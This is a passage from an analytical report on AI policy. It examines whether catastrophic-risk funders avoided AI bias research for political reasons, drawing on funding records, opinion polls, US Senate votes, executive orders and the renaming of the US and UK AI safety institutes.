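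His other example is closer to the argument about bias. Researchers on "digital minds" study whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Moskovitz thought this work was valuable, but feared it would encourage people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew part of the comment, writing that readers had misunderstood it, and said he wanted a different donor to take on the work. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund it.

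The main catastrophic-risk funder worried that a neighbouring topic, digital minds, could give the public the wrong idea about AI safety. This makes it more believable that somebody at a foundation had the same worry about bias research, but it doesn't show that anybody did. The two topics would also mislead people in different ways, since digital minds might make AI safety look like science fiction, while bias research might make it look like a partisan cause.

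Moskovitz also said he gave few details about individual decisions because he thought every explanation gave critics more to attack. He wrote, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." His silence about bias research is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

The timing also makes it harder to explain the distance from AI ethics by a fear for reputation. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview, Habryka argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, in his view, a project's risk to the donor's reputation had to be obviously low, not just low. But Open Philanthropy had been making large AI grants since at least 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI. A change in 2023 or 2024 can't explain what it didn't fund before then. Moskovitz may have had similar worries earlier, but Habryka's account is about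 the change.

### A catastrophic-risk funder with a fairness track

At least one other funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, created a way to support fairness projects. It recommends grants that come largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported research on catastrophic AI risk. According to its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information*, the fund added two tracks in 2024 for projects that serve freedom and fairness, each with its own advisers. The fund calculates its recommendations from the advisers' and donor's estimates of how much good additional money would do at each organisation.

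The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks down the money by the values applicants aimed to serve. The shares here are calculated from its figures.

| What the application targeted | Recommended in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fairness nor freedom | $18.91 million | 55% |
| Both fairness and freedom | $10.71 million | 31% |
| Fairness only | $3.60 million | 10% |
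| Freedom only | $1.11 million | 3% |

Applications that named fairness, alone or with freedom, received about $14.3 million, or 42% of the total. Much less may have gone to research on bias, because an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk could also argue that its work serves fairness, and had a reason to do so when money was set aside for fairness. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, a page in a third-party database, lists a 2025 grant of $170,000 to the Responsible AI Lab of Angelina Wang, a Cornell researcher who studies fairness in AI. The grant was about 0.5% of the money recommended that year.

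The same database lists $189,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation in July 2023. If both entries are right, the fund has supported a fairness researcher and a right-leaning think tank. The tracks also combine values that appeal to different parties. The University of Southern California's *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice to its own academics about the 2025 round, lists freedom of speech, privacy and private property among the fund's interests. A funder that wanted to support fairness without taking a side could reasonably have paired it with values like these. The fund says it supports both fairness and freedom because it considers them crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing.

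The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced its fairness track in 2024, when Gemini's images made "woke AI" a common complaint. It kept both special tracks for 2026, although the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives the main track $10 million to $20 million, more than either of them. At least one catastrophic-risk funder, then, evidently did not think the word "fairness" would ruin its cause. A fund with one main donor and no ambition to lobby Congress may have less to lose than Open Philanthropy, whose grantees advise both parties.

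### Encode without "Justice"

Campaigners have also moved between the two fields. Encode, which helped lead the 2025 campaign against a ban on state AI laws, began in 2020 as Encode Justice. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, was a high-school student who organised opposition to a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Opponents feared the scores would be biased against Black defendants. The group later took up catastrophic risk and co-sponsored California's SB 1047 under its original name.

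Encode has since dropped "Justice" from its name. The shorter name suits a group with a wider agenda, and might also appeal more to Republicans or to donors who avoid AI ethics. We can't tell from the change alone which of these mattered, if any did. The order of events suggests that Encode could work on catastrophic risks under its old name. It also kept its old allies after the change, campaigning alongside civil-rights groups against preemption.

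### Other explanations for the distance

Critics who worked on present harms offered a different account of the funders' motives. Politico's report quoted Deborah Raji, co-author of the critique of *Concrete Problems*, who feared that attention to extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would make only one serious attempt at AI legislation before losing interest. If so, time spent on catastrophe would leave less for people AI was already harming.

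Neither of them suggested that Open Philanthropy stayed away from bias research because it looked left-wing. The critics Politico quoted focused more on money. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Raji and Venkatasubramanian argued that the licensing rules some Open Philanthropy grantees favoured would protect the leading companies from competitors. A funder with these ties might also prefer Congress to focus on future systems, because rules on bias would restrict products already on sale.

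Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that it acted for financial gain "misguided", and argued that rules on the most powerful models would raise costs for the largest companies in particular. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine also said that many of the AI policy grantees did not particularly share Open Philanthropy's concerns about catastrophe. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, told Politico that some of its researchers emphasised AI's real-world harms as well as long-term risks.

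Three simpler explanations don't involve strategy or profit. Funders may have judged that catastrophe would hurt far more people and that fewer donors were trying to prevent it. They may have disliked progressive politics, or they may have wanted nothing to do with researchers who attacked them. Community members have offered some support for each explanation, but none of it comes from a funder. In a LessWrong discussion of why the site's users neglected research on bias, one participant thought the public was already about as worried as it should be, and added that the subject could draw people into polarised debates. Another thought that users had been sarcastic about model bias until researchers found models biased against white people, and had then become very interested. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that the movement's focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction", and grant-makers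 might hesitate to fund someone who described their work that way. More than one of these explanations could be true, and people at the same foundation could have had different reasons.

Records of which projects each funder turned down would help to separate these reasons. If the reason was scale, funders should have been equally uninterested in present harms that aren't associated with either party, such as AI-assisted fraud or faulty medical software. If they supported that work and avoided only bias, politics is a more likely reason. A funder that disliked progressive politics might still have paid for a study of bias against conservatives, whereas one that feared any partisan label would have refused that too. If hostility was the reason, the same fairness project should have had a better chance when the applicant was on good terms with the safety community. Funders that feared the "woke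 AI" label in particular should have become more cautious after December 2022, when the label began to spread.

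## Whether bias is a partisan matter for voters and for Congress

A funder who avoided bias research for party-political reasons assumed that Americans see bias as a left-wing concern and catastrophe as a concern for everyone. Polls of voters from 2024 to 2026 give little support for this, since most Republicans favour rules against biased AI. Politicians are more divided than voters, and their actions on AI in 2024 and 2025 are a better test of how much a link with bias work could hurt a funder.

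### What voters think of rules against biased AI

*Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports a May 2026 online poll of 1,000 adults, plus 400 more from four minority groups. Three quarters of adults, including 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans, favoured making companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing prove that their systems do not discriminate by race, gender or disability. The parties were 12 points apart on testing systems for racial and gender bias before their use in such decisions, and 16 points apart on preventing uses of AI that would discriminate by income, race or gender.

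The gap between the parties is wider for strong support. The Leadership Conference, the civil-rights coalition that commissioned the poll, reports that 63% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans strongly favoured the requirement on companies. The gaps on the other two policies were 16 and 18 points. A Republican senator could conclude that most of his voters would accept such a rule, but fewer would reward him for it.

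The poll probably overstates support for the policies. Its sponsor campaigns for them, the questions included no argument against them, and few people will tell a pollster that they favour discrimination.

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 about a rule requiring AI systems that make important decisions about people to pass tests before going into general use. The tests would check whether a system followed regulations and professional best practice, kept data secure, and avoided treating people worse because of their race, gender, religion, age, sexual orientation or nationality. Respondents rated five arguments for the rule and five against before saying whether they supported it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

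The argument about bias was the least persuasive of the five in favour of the rule. 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats found it convincing, while at least 83% of both parties found each of the other four convincing. The most persuasive argument against the rule was that officials would put their own bias into the tests and make AI serve liberal or conservative values instead of doing its job. The researchers took this argument from a conservative group's article about a plot to "make AI woke", but 69% of Democrats found it convincing, as did 73% of Republicans.

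So bias seems to be a slightly weak argument for AI regulation, but about equally weak with both parties. Most Republican voters in the survey supported a package that included bias tests, though the survey didn't measure what they thought of the tests alone. Respondents may also have been too agreeable, because majorities of both parties found all ten arguments convincing, including the ones that contradicted each other.

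McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) had a better sample in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2024, they surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by choosing home addresses at random. Of these, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. On regulation in general, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more worried that the government would do too little than too much. Voss found the same nine-point gap on making companies prove that they do not discriminate. Republicans may be slightly less supportive of regulation, whatever its purpose.

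### Voters on catastrophe

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI safety laws, so it too had an interest in the result. In the poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Like a ban on discrimination, that proposal is hard to oppose. 78% of voters preferred mandatory standards against extreme risks, such as AI that creates bioweapons or evades human control, while 8% preferred no regulation.

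The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports the institute's finding that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies release them widely. This 12-point gap is the same size as the one on testing for racial and gender bias.

International cooperation divides voters most, and it matters greatly to people who think only a treaty could prevent a catastrophe. Gallup found that 58% of Democrats but 30% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies. Fox News (2026) found in a May poll that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. The parties may disagree less when the question is more concrete. When the Maryland researchers asked about a treaty against weapons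 that fire without a human decision, with inspections by a United Nations agency, about three quarters of each party were in favour.

| Policy | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must prove AI does not discriminate | Voss | 81% | 72% | 9 |
| Test for racial and gender bias before use | Voss | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Prevent discriminatory uses of AI | Voss | 82% | 66% | 16 |
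| Test high-impact AI, for bias among other things | Program for Public Consultation | 81% | 84% | 3 |
| Off switch for the most powerful AI | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Review the most advanced models before release | Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | Program for Public Consultation | 77% | 75% | 2 |
| Develop AI with a broad group of allies | Gallup | 58% | 30% | 28 |

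The polls used different samples and wording, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. But the partisan gaps on bias fall within the range of those on safety, and the widest gap is on a question unrelated to bias.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports similar results from a survey that asked the same people about both safety and bias. The survey covered 1,756 Americans in the first week of March 2024, about a week after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important various features were to them when choosing an AI service. Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content averaged 5.65, and reducing bias averaged 5.54. Portraying "an aspirational view of society", which is closer to what critics accused Google of doing, averaged 4.55.

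Democrats put more weight than other respondents on all four features in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's US survey, including safety and accuracy. The researchers had expected Republicans to accept safety measures and oppose bias mitigation. Party made less difference to Americans' views on bias than support for the Green Party did in the same survey in Germany. However, the estimate for party controls for whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, so it leaves out part of the political divide. The question was also about choosing a product, and someone may want an unbiased chatbot without wanting a law that requires one.

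None of these polls tests bundling directly. A pollster could do so by describing an AI safety bill to half of a sample and the same bill with a bias clause to the other half, then comparing how many Republicans support each version. The AI Policy Institute found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of its wording, but none of the versions it describes is about bias.

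*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) comes closest to such an experiment, though it covered algorithms rather than bills. Participants judged hiring and bail systems that were fair, discriminatory, or "affirmative", meaning that the systems favoured disadvantaged groups. In hiring, people's political leaning affected how fair and trustworthy they found the different types, but only slightly, accounting for about 2% of the variation in their answers. In bail decisions, racial groups differed only in their opinion of the affirmative systems.

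Voss asked only about preventing discrimination, not about which of the conflicting standards of fairness a system should meet, so the answers may make bias research look less divisive than it is.

### How opinion moves with the presidency

Trust in government regulation of AI depends heavily on who is president. In August 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2025). In March 2025, under Trump, Pew asked a slightly different question and found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than among Democrats. By February 2026, Democrats had become the more sceptical party on the original question too (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

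The Republicans who told the Maryland researchers they wanted government tests may therefore have been picturing tests run by Trump's officials. Their support could shrink if a Democrat ran the tests.

Opinions of AI companies have also begun to split by party. Republicans and Democrats viewed them similarly in 2024, according to a Harris poll in The Washington Times (2026), but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Voters are less sure that the parties differ on policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of both parties said she would have done about the same, far more agreement than on other issues. If AI is becoming partisan among voters, the change seems to follow Trump's support for the industry rather than any association with bias work.

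### Local officials

The argument about losing votes in Congress depends more on elected officials than on voters, and officials were more clearly divided by party before "woke AI" became a national issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares local policymakers' answers from 2022 and 2023. Republicans were significantly less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for hiring software.

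But Republican officials were also less supportive of nearly everything else. On the study's scale, being Republican lowered support for hiring audits by 0.39, for rules on AI in parole and sentencing by 0.40, for government regulation of AI in general by 0.36, and for a tax on companies that use robots by 0.30. The partisan gap on hiring audits was therefore only slightly larger than the gap on AI regulation in general. A funder who avoided bias research but supported other AI regulation would still have faced most of this opposition.

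### What Biden's order put together

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with catastrophic risk and discrimination in separate sections. For catastrophic risk, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

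Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. This applied to any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

In the section on equity and civil rights, Biden asked the Justice Department to examine the use of AI in policing, sentencing and parole. He told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, and the housing department to give similar advice on tenant screening. Other sections covered workers, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, a small body for testing advanced models within the federal standards agency NIST.

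The order's reporting duties did not depend on its section on equity, so a later president could have kept one and cancelled the other. But opponents attacked the order as a whole. In July 2024 Republicans adopted a platform that promised to repeal it. The platform, quoted by the government-technology news site MeriTalk, said that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

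This is some of the best evidence for the fear of bundling, because the Republican Party's platform described a policy that included catastrophic-risk rules as left-wing. But the platform gave two objections, and the first, about innovation, would have applied to the reporting requirements even if Biden had never mentioned civil rights.

### The Senate committee session of July 2024

Three weeks after Republicans adopted their platform, the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, had written it with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker also sponsored it. Under the bill, the institute would have tested advanced models and written voluntary guidelines for companies. More than 45 companies and groups, including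 AI safety advocates, urged Congress to pass the bill.

Blackburn's reasons show how a conservative could defend an AI safety institute. In *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), a statement from her office, she praised the national laboratory in her state and said the bill would identify regulations that held back innovation. She also hoped AI would help detect fentanyl and improve border security, but she did not mention bias or extinction.

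The day before the session, Axios reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, and that other senators feared they would take up hours. One, which no other senator had co-sponsored, would have replaced the bill's whole text with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations in Biden's order or in the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It would also have required congressional approval for all major AI rules from the Commerce Department and stopped federal agencies from promoting the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist.

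Cruz opened on 31 July by saying that some rich AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating the power and danger of their inventions and that the existential dangers were "all theoretical", according to Transformer. He warned that regulation would give China the lead. He then complained that NIST's latest guidance on AI risks included misinformation, environmental damage and the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases". MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from big technology companies.

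Cruz then proposed rescinding Biden's order. The committee rejected this 14 to 12, on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*. Cantwell objected that the order was not in any of the bills before the committee, and Cruz answered that several of those bills were meant to expand it. The debate was about an institute for testing advanced models, but Cantwell, a Democrat, also argued that AI was creating real threats and gave the example of companies that use personal data to charge people discriminatory prices.

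The vote is weaker evidence that bias is a partisan issue than it may seem, because senators can divide by party on many subjects. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary (2024) records another 14–12 vote from the same session, on an amendment to a broadband bill.

Next, Cruz tried to require the approval of both houses of Congress before federal agencies signed international agreements on AI. He feared that officials would use such agreements as a "backdoor" for European-style regulation. Young was the only Republican to join the Democrats in voting no, and the amendment failed. Cruz's objection was about foreign influence and would have applied equally to an agreement on bioweapons.

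Cruz did win on equity. The committee accepted by voice vote an amendment that would have the president forbid federal agencies to issue certain kinds of rules or guidance on AI. According to Transformer, these included any statement that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". A disparate-impact assessment compares how a system's decisions fall on different groups, as the four-fifths test does for hiring. MeriTalk describes the text more narrowly, as a ban on guidance that one race or sex is superior or that the country is fundamentally racist or sexist, which few senators would want to vote against.

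A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so the public can't tell which Democrats agreed. In the statements quoted by MeriTalk and Communications Daily, neither Cantwell nor Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, explains why the majority accepted the text. Democrats had just shown they had the votes to defeat Cruz, so they must have thought the text was not worth fighting over. They may have wanted to save time, since scheduling conflicts and policy disputes had already delayed the session more than once. They may also have hoped to remove the text before the bill became law.

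The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. It also approved a bill requiring companies to assess the risks in detail before using AI where failure could do the most harm, and Cruz's own bill against sharing sexual deepfakes. Republicans on the committee could evidently accept some AI regulation from either party.

The session supports part of the case for keeping AI safety away from bias work. Cruz singled out equity language, and Democrats dropped it to advance a safety bill, which suggests they considered it a liability. A funder whose grantees had written that language would have seen their work dropped.

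But Cruz also dismissed catastrophic risk and attacked the institute for its ties to the White House and big technology companies, so removing equity from federal guidance would have met only one of his objections. The three Republican sponsors had also backed the bill before his amendment, even though the institute existed because of an order with a whole section on civil rights.

The full Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

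### Why the reporting duties fell

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. He used the same document to withdraw dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, including the racial-equity order that Rufo had attacked in 2023, and he introduced the list with a complaint about diversity, equity and inclusion. Three days later he signed an order on AI that called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It required officials to review everything done under Biden's AI order and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership.

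Trump may have revoked the reporting duties because they were attached to equity provisions, because Biden had imposed them, or because they were regulation. His stated reasons best support the first explanation, but he gave them for revoking dozens of orders on many subjects, so they are weak evidence of why he revoked any particular one.

Trump's treatment of Biden's other AI policies is more informative. A week before leaving office, Biden signed an order to speed up the building of AI data centres on federal land. Trump left it in force until July 2025, so Biden's signature alone was not enough to make him revoke a policy immediately. In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips. That rule was about national security and had no section on civil rights, but officials considered it a burden on American companies. These are only two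 cases, but both fit the explanation that Trump's officials disliked regulation.

Cruz also seems to have objected to more than equity. He proposed a ten-year moratorium on all the regulations in Biden's order and included a separate clause against equity guidance, which would have been enough if equity had been his only objection.

Trump's second order gave his officials a chance to save the reporting duties without the equity section, but they did not do so. The duties would therefore probably have ended even if Biden had left civil rights out. Still, the equity section made the repeal easier to present to conservatives, and it may have made some Republicans less willing to defend the rest.

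An advocate who had lobbied Congress for AI safety laws blamed the choice of an executive order. In a 2025 forum discussion, the advocate recalled urging people in the field to support only bills with sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. The advocate also thought this order was too weak to justify the damage. Under it, a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and still release it. Preventing such a release would have required further laws, which needed support from the Republicans whom the order had bypassed.

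Another participant disagreed, arguing that companies have a strong reason to avoid bad test results if they have to report them, and that the order had helped make safety testing a normal subject in Washington. Many people also believed that Congress would do nothing significant for years, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short.

The Future of AI Innovation Act gives some support to both of them. It had three Republican sponsors but got no further than the committee, so passing the advocate's test did not guarantee success. If it had become law, however, it would have given the institute, which the Trump administration later renamed, a mandate that no president could cancel alone.

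The advocate said that Republican staff in Congress were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk in 2025 and were waiting to hear the new administration's position. By this account, the error had little to do with bias, since an order that didn't mention civil rights would still have belonged to one party. But the two problems are connected, because Biden could combine equity and catastrophic risk in one order only because he didn't need Republican votes. When Democrats on the Commerce Committee wanted to advance a bill with Republican sponsors, they accepted a ban on equity guidance within one session.

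## What the US and UK governments cut and what they kept

The US AI Safety Institute continued after the Biden order that led to its creation was revoked, as did its British counterpart after the Conservative government that founded it lost power. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and narrowed their remits. Both institutes had done some work on bias as well as catastrophic risk, so the changes to them allow a closer comparison of how governments treated the two subjects than most votes in Congress do.

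### A Labour government narrows its institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

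How much the institute gave up is unclear. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But the institute had counted biased output among its early findings in February 2024, so bias had been at least partly within its remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the technology industry, objected more to the government's new partnership with the defence laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn towards military uses of advanced AI, which it considered dangerous in themselves.

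Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He said other parts of his department were dealing with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, whereas the taskforce the institute grew out of had started with £100 million. The government had therefore kept bias research going, but outside its best-funded AI research body.

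Kyle also wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Such research continued after the institute changed its name, although it is less obviously useful to soldiers or police than research on cyber-attacks.

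Kyle is unlikely to have made this decision because he disliked bias research as left-wing. His party, Labour, had passed Britain's main law against discrimination, the Equality Act, in 2010. He may have wanted to divide the work clearly between teams, or to reassure companies. He presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and announced an agreement with Anthropic at the same time.

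Kyle may also have wanted to please Washington. Fortune (2025) compared his remarks with Vice President Vance's message in Paris that governments should not be risk-averse about AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. If this was Kyle's motive, American party politics indirectly influenced a Labour government. He did not mention this aim in the press release or his letter, but a minister would have had little reason to admit it.

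### New terms for American researchers

The US institute seemed to be in more danger than the British one. On 20 February 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed whether the Trump administration would gut it through layoffs at NIST, its parent agency. Researchers on catastrophic risk therefore had reason to fear for their jobs too, although Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary responsible for NIST, had praised the agency's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

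In early March NIST sent a new agreement to members of the institute's consortium, a group of outside organisations that did research with it. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. It linked the change to Trump's January order against "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also reported that Trump's directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

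These are press accounts, not the text of the agreement, and a team can drop a word from its objectives without dropping a project. If they are accurate, the new administration objected to more than bias work, because NIST removed safety along with fairness. The change was probably still harder on fairness researchers. A team that tests whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen can call its work security, but there is no equally politically safe name for measuring whether a model treats Black and white applicants differently.

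Lutnick announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", yet he gave the centre mostly national security tasks. Its staff would test AI models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", under voluntary agreements with companies. They would also assess foreign systems and look for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave). The statement mentioned neither bias nor the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

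In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from lawmakers in both parties, among others. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wanted the centre to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity. But he was right that the tests for dangerous abilities would continue.

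### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its wider policy in the *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide, published in 2023, that organisations use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

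This instruction was narrower than an order to stop addressing bias. NIST's 2023 framework lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The passage on diversity, equity and inclusion is mainly about an organisation's workforce, including who assesses the risks, so NIST could delete it and still advise a bank to check whether its lending model treats groups unequally. In March slides, NIST (2026) listed the revision among the plan's tasks for the agency, next to national-security tests, but the slides do not show that it had finished the revision.

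The same officials supported several kinds of research that catastrophic-risk funders have paid for. They acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack, with help from CAISI. They also wanted the Defense Department, CAISI and other agencies to organise an event for academics to test AI systems for weaknesses.

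Their reason was military. An unpredictable model is hard to use in defence or other settings "where lives are at stake", and understanding models better would let the United States use AI more fully there. A researcher who fears losing control of AI may want the same experiments, but might use the results to argue against deploying a system at all.

The plan also gave CAISI some bias research, on whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censor answers. ARI thought much of the plan reflected an emerging consensus between the parties, but worried that a recommendation that the government buy only "objective" language models could alienate Democrats concerned about misinformation and bias.

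### The order on "woke AI"

Trump carried out that recommendation the same day with Executive Order 14319. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the signing, according to Michigan Public (2025). A senior official told FedScoop that DEI was the "main" target.

The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) sets two conditions for any large language model federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars the model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or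 can easily find out about them.

The order restricts which models agencies can buy, but companies can still sell any chatbot they like to the public. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work. But a company that wants a federal contract must accept the two conditions. If it breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. A company that sells the same model to everyone might change its public product to avoid these penalties.

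Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. He told agencies to put the conditions into all new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. He gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and provide a way for staff to report answers that broke the conditions. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

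Vought divided the information that agencies collect from vendors into a compulsory minimum and an optional extra.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | The standing instructions that shape the model's answers |
| A summary of the model's training, risks and test scores | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests |
| Guides for users | Details of filters that block certain outputs |
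| A way for users to report answers that break the conditions | Training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments |

An agency can therefore follow the memorandum without specifically asking for bias test results, although a vendor's summary may include some. Vought also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), where practicable. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* compared the memorandum to the government's normal handling of high-risk contracts, and noted that the word "woke" appeared only in the title of Trump's order.

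Vought did not require agencies to apply these conditions to national-security systems, but he encouraged them to do so where practicable. He noted that other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, already covered those systems. Trump had told the budget office to make such exceptions. Both men seem to have been less willing to let a campaign against ideological bias interfere with military and intelligence work than with the rest of government.

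### The bias research that conservatives wanted

What Trump counted as DEI in AI included "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", which fairness researchers have spent years trying to measure. He gave the example of a model that would make images celebrating the achievements of people of other races but not of white people. A tester can detect this by comparing the model's answers to matching requests. Vought's example of a bias test also used pairs of prompts, on political topics.

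Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the party named, and a model refuses 30 of the requests about Republicans (15%) and 10 of those about Democrats (5%). That gap is good evidence of unequal treatment.

Questions of fact are harder. Suppose the tester collects 100 claims by politicians from each party, and 30 of the first party's are false and 20 of the second party's are. A model that judges every claim correctly will reject 30 from the first party and 20 from the second. If its developers adjust it to reject 25 from each, it must accept at least five false claims from the first party and reject at least five true ones from the second.

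Truth-seeking can therefore conflict with neutrality if neutrality means equal results, just as equal error rates can conflict with equal selection rates in hiring. Trump's emphasis on accuracy suggests he would accept unequal results in such a case, but many fairness researchers would also choose accuracy here. Agencies still have to decide which claims to test and who judges whether they are false, and those choices could easily favour one party.

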